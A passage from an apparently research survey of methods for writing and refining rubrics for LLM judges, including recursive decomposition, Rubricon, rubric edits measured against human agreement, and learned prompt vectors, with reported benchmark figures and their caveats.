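Disagreement between judges also can't reveal a clause that they all misread in the same way. One HealthBench criterion fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a response that contained only such questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response broke the rule but marked the criterion as met. If all five judges had made this mistake, there would have been no disagreement, and the clause would have looked clear.

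### Writing criteria from strong and weak answers

The best evidence that rubrics can improve without human labels comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, recursive rubric decomposition, writes a new rubric for every question. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria. If more than two answers meet a criterion, it is too broad to tell them apart, and the model splits it into narrower ones. The method drops criteria that repeat others or that favour answers by Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, over answers by GPT-4o. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from about seven criteria to 20.

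GPT-4o then used the rubrics to choose the better of two answers. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and PPE contains 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric | Correct choices, JudgeBench | Correct choices, PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
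| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The gain was 17.7 points on JudgeBench but only 6.6 on PPE, which is the better guide to human preferences. When Llama 3.1 405B both wrote the rubrics and judged, the gains were 7.4 points on JudgeBench and 4.0 on PPE.

Much of the JudgeBench gain seems to depend on Gemini's sample answers. When GPT-4o supplied all the sample answers, the score was only 62.3%. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, so Gemini's answers may have worked like an answer key. Showing GPT-4o the same sample answers without a rubric would have tested this.

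Shen and colleagues also explain mathematically why more criteria should help. In the simplest case, with *m* equally good and equally weighted criteria,

chance of choosing the worse answer ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))).

Here μ is how strongly each criterion favors the better answer, σ² is how noisy its verdicts are, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and each new criterion lowers the limit. If ρ is 0.5, 20 criteria are equivalent to no more than 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent ones. The method therefore removes near-duplicates and adjusts the weights for correlation.

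The argument requires every criterion to favour the better answer, so the method needs a way to tell which answer is better. It assumes that GPT-4o writes better answers than Llama 3 8B, which is reasonable for mathematics. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend switching off the filter in such cases. The assumption would be of little use to the editor, because a stronger model's article isn't necessarily less biased.

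Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use a similar comparison. Their method writes five draft rubrics for a question and calculates an "edge" for each criterion:

edge = share of the strong model's answers that pass − share of the weak model's answers that pass

The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge and then looks for gaps in it. For example, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion, another looks for what that answer still lacks, and the omissions become new criteria. Finally, the method removes criteria that clearly favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could meet. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a friend who is struggling to breathe after eating peanuts. One draft criterion prohibited describing over-the-counter medicine as adequate treatment. The method removed this criterion because an answer could meet it without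 saying anything useful.

A language model ranked eight models' answers using Rubricon's generated rubrics and rubrics written by experts. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for recursive decomposition, a relative gain of 9%. Because a language model applied both kinds of rubric, this correlation doesn't directly measure agreement with people. On pairs of answers that people had compared, Rubricon chose the preferred one 59.8% of the time and the next-best method 59.3%, with standard errors of almost two percentage points. Those pairs were deliberately difficult, and nearly half of the comparisons didn't count because the two scores were too close.

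Rubricon uses no human preference labels, but it did receive experts' step-by-step reasoning for legal and financial questions and expert-written answers for HealthBench. This material doesn't explain Rubricon's lead over recursive decomposition, because both methods received it in this comparison and the lead was largest on consumer questions that came with no expert material.

Reference answers can also make rubrics worse. Tkachenko and colleagues compared model answers with an expert's and turned the flaws they found into criteria. The new criteria often required the expert's particular choices, even when other answers were just as good. The researchers recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

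Both methods identify signs of a generally better answer, which suits questions where stronger models are reliably better. But someone refining a criterion for bias or politeness usually has a particular standard in mind, and comparing strong and weak models reveals nothing about that standard.

### Edits that raise agreement with people

Some rubric changes increase judges' agreement with human raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several changes using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, which scored student essays and checked whether replies followed instructions. The researchers changed only the judges' rubrics, and the human raters had used the originals.

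Asking about each requirement separately made the largest difference. GPT-4o's tau with human judgments was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions about a reply at once, and 0.464 when each question was a separate request. Llama's rose from 0.166 to 0.445. Both models tended to answer "yes" to everything when they received the questions together.

Adding context and three scored examples helped GPT-4o judge the essays. On word choice in one set, for instance, its tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same edit lowered Llama's tau from 0.547 to 0.507, so a team that changes its judge model should retest its examples.

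Splitting a rubric into parts didn't reliably help. For instruction-following, a single overall score from GPT-4o correlated better with human judgments (tau of 0.536) than scores from separate questions did (0.464). The separate questions counted every requirement equally, but a person may care much more about some than others, so combining the scores requires weights that match the user's priorities.

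Adding the essay examples clarified the wording and, because they carried human scores, showed the judge where people had set the boundaries between scores. Han and Kim also added examples to some clauses, but they took the labels from the judges' unanimous verdicts, so these examples could only reinforce what the judges already agreed on.

### Rewriting a rubric against human judgements

A rewrite guided directly by human labels can raise agreement much more, although the increase is easy to overestimate. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to help train an AI facilitator for three-person text discussions. At a given point in a discussion, the judge compares two possible moves, such as asking a quiet member for an opinion and staying silent.

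With the first rubric, the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.29. A facilitator trained with that rubric learned to intervene after a fixed number of turns, which no human annotator had asked for. The researchers then collected four votes on each of 50 decision points from a pool of 20 people. They compared these votes with the judge's verdicts and found that people first considered how the discussion was going, since a question that helped a stalled discussion could interrupt a productive one. Under the new rubric, the judge classifies the state of the discussion before looking at either move. The rubric also caps the score of a move with certain faults, such as misdescribing what people have said.

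Kappa rose to 0.70, and the judge matched the majority on 40 of the 50 points. But the researchers appear to have measured this on the same points that guided the rewrite, and they describe no separate check, so some of the improvement may be overfitting. Even on new points, 40 matches out of 50 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

Live discussions tested the judge indirectly. Groups with the facilitator trained on the new judge reported less friction than earlier groups with hand-written facilitator instructions (1.42 against 1.60 on a scale of 1 to 5). But they rated the facilitator 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive, although they had expected less of it beforehand. The judge's preferences seem to match only some of what participants valued.

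*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows how large the gap between tuning cases and other cases can be. Most of the report is about automated review of legal documents such as contracts, but its six-round attempt to improve a judge used 54 software directories, which the judge rated for quality from 1 to 5.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
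| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one kind of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Reasoning steps to verify the score | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of fault | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output worked. The first conclusion fits the figures, but the second rests on only five more matches than in the previous round. Chance would produce a change that large about one time in 16, even if no match had been lost (2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06). The lower average error does support the second conclusion, and writing reasons first takes little extra effort. EvalAssist's judge already writes its reasons first.

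Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so the experiment mostly measured agreement with another model. The judge matched 80% of the labels on a 15-directory subset used for tuning, compared with 52% on the full set. If those were the 15 directories the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting could explain the difference, but so could the change from human to model labels.

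### Learning from labels without rewriting the rubric

With enough human labels, a team can also adjust the judge without rewording its instructions. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) placed 32 learned vectors (lists of numbers) before the judge's written instructions. The model processes these vectors like words, but they don't correspond to any text. Training changes only these numbers, to bring the judge's scores closer to people's.

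The researchers trained the vectors on 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization, and tested them on another 1,941. Agreement with people rose in all 12 combinations of four models and three qualities. For the smallest model, alpha on bias rose from −0.762 to 0.746. It started so low because the model had given nearly every reply one of the two worst scores. For each combination, the researchers reported whichever of two training setups did better on the test set, which slightly inflates the results. Repeated runs mostly confirmed the gains.

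The same experiment also tested giving the judges the longer guidelines written for the human annotators, with no training. Alpha for toxicity rose from −0.398 to 0.757 for one model and from −0.539 to 0.644 for another. The second model had partly reversed the scale, although the short rubric stated that 5 meant non-toxic. The guidelines had mixed effects on bias and personalization, and the learned vectors outperformed them in every combination. Still, a team that already has instructions for human raters should try them on its judge before collecting thousands of labels.

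The vectors have a serious drawback: they make a criterion harder to understand. For the best-performing model, they worked about as well without the written rubric, so reading the rubric no longer revealed what standard the judge was applying. The editor could spot a gap in her written definition of "Biased", but not in a list of numbers. The researchers also trained a separate set of vectors for each model and quality. Few people refining a criterion have 9,615 rated replies, and the data scientist's client with 20 samples would have to rely on a written rubric.

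### Why real outputs should come first

The results for recursive decomposition strongly support reading outputs before writing criteria. GPT-4o judged worse with a rubric written from the question alone than with no rubric. The rubric's criteria may have been so general that both answers often met all of them. When the model that wrote the rubric could see sample answers, the score rose by 23.9 points on JudgeBench and 9.5 on PPE. The samples were answers to the same questions the judge was then tested on. For someone tuning a judge for a customer support chatbot, the equivalent samples would be that chatbot's own replies.

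Grading real outputs can also reveal missing criteria, as it did for EvalGen's participants. After people had voted on moves in real conversations, the facilitation team first noticed that the state of the discussion matters.

Models can still save people some of the work. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, and then a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what they should mean. The editor could do this by running a judge with two versions of her criterion on 100 real articles. She would then need to label only the articles on which the verdicts differ, because for a yes-or-no criterion

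difference in agreement = (articles on which she sides with version A − articles on which she sides with version B) / all articles.

If the verdicts differ on ten of the 100 articles and she sides with version A on seven, then A agrees with her on four more articles than version B does (7 − 3 = 4). Ten labels are enough to establish this for the 100 articles, but a split of seven to three could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence about future ones. To find out how often both versions are wrong together, she would also have to label a sample of the articles on which they agree.

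A generator would help here by writing more articles that the two versions would score differently, such as ones that give both sides equal space but unequal prominence. Her labels on those articles would show more clearly which version she means.
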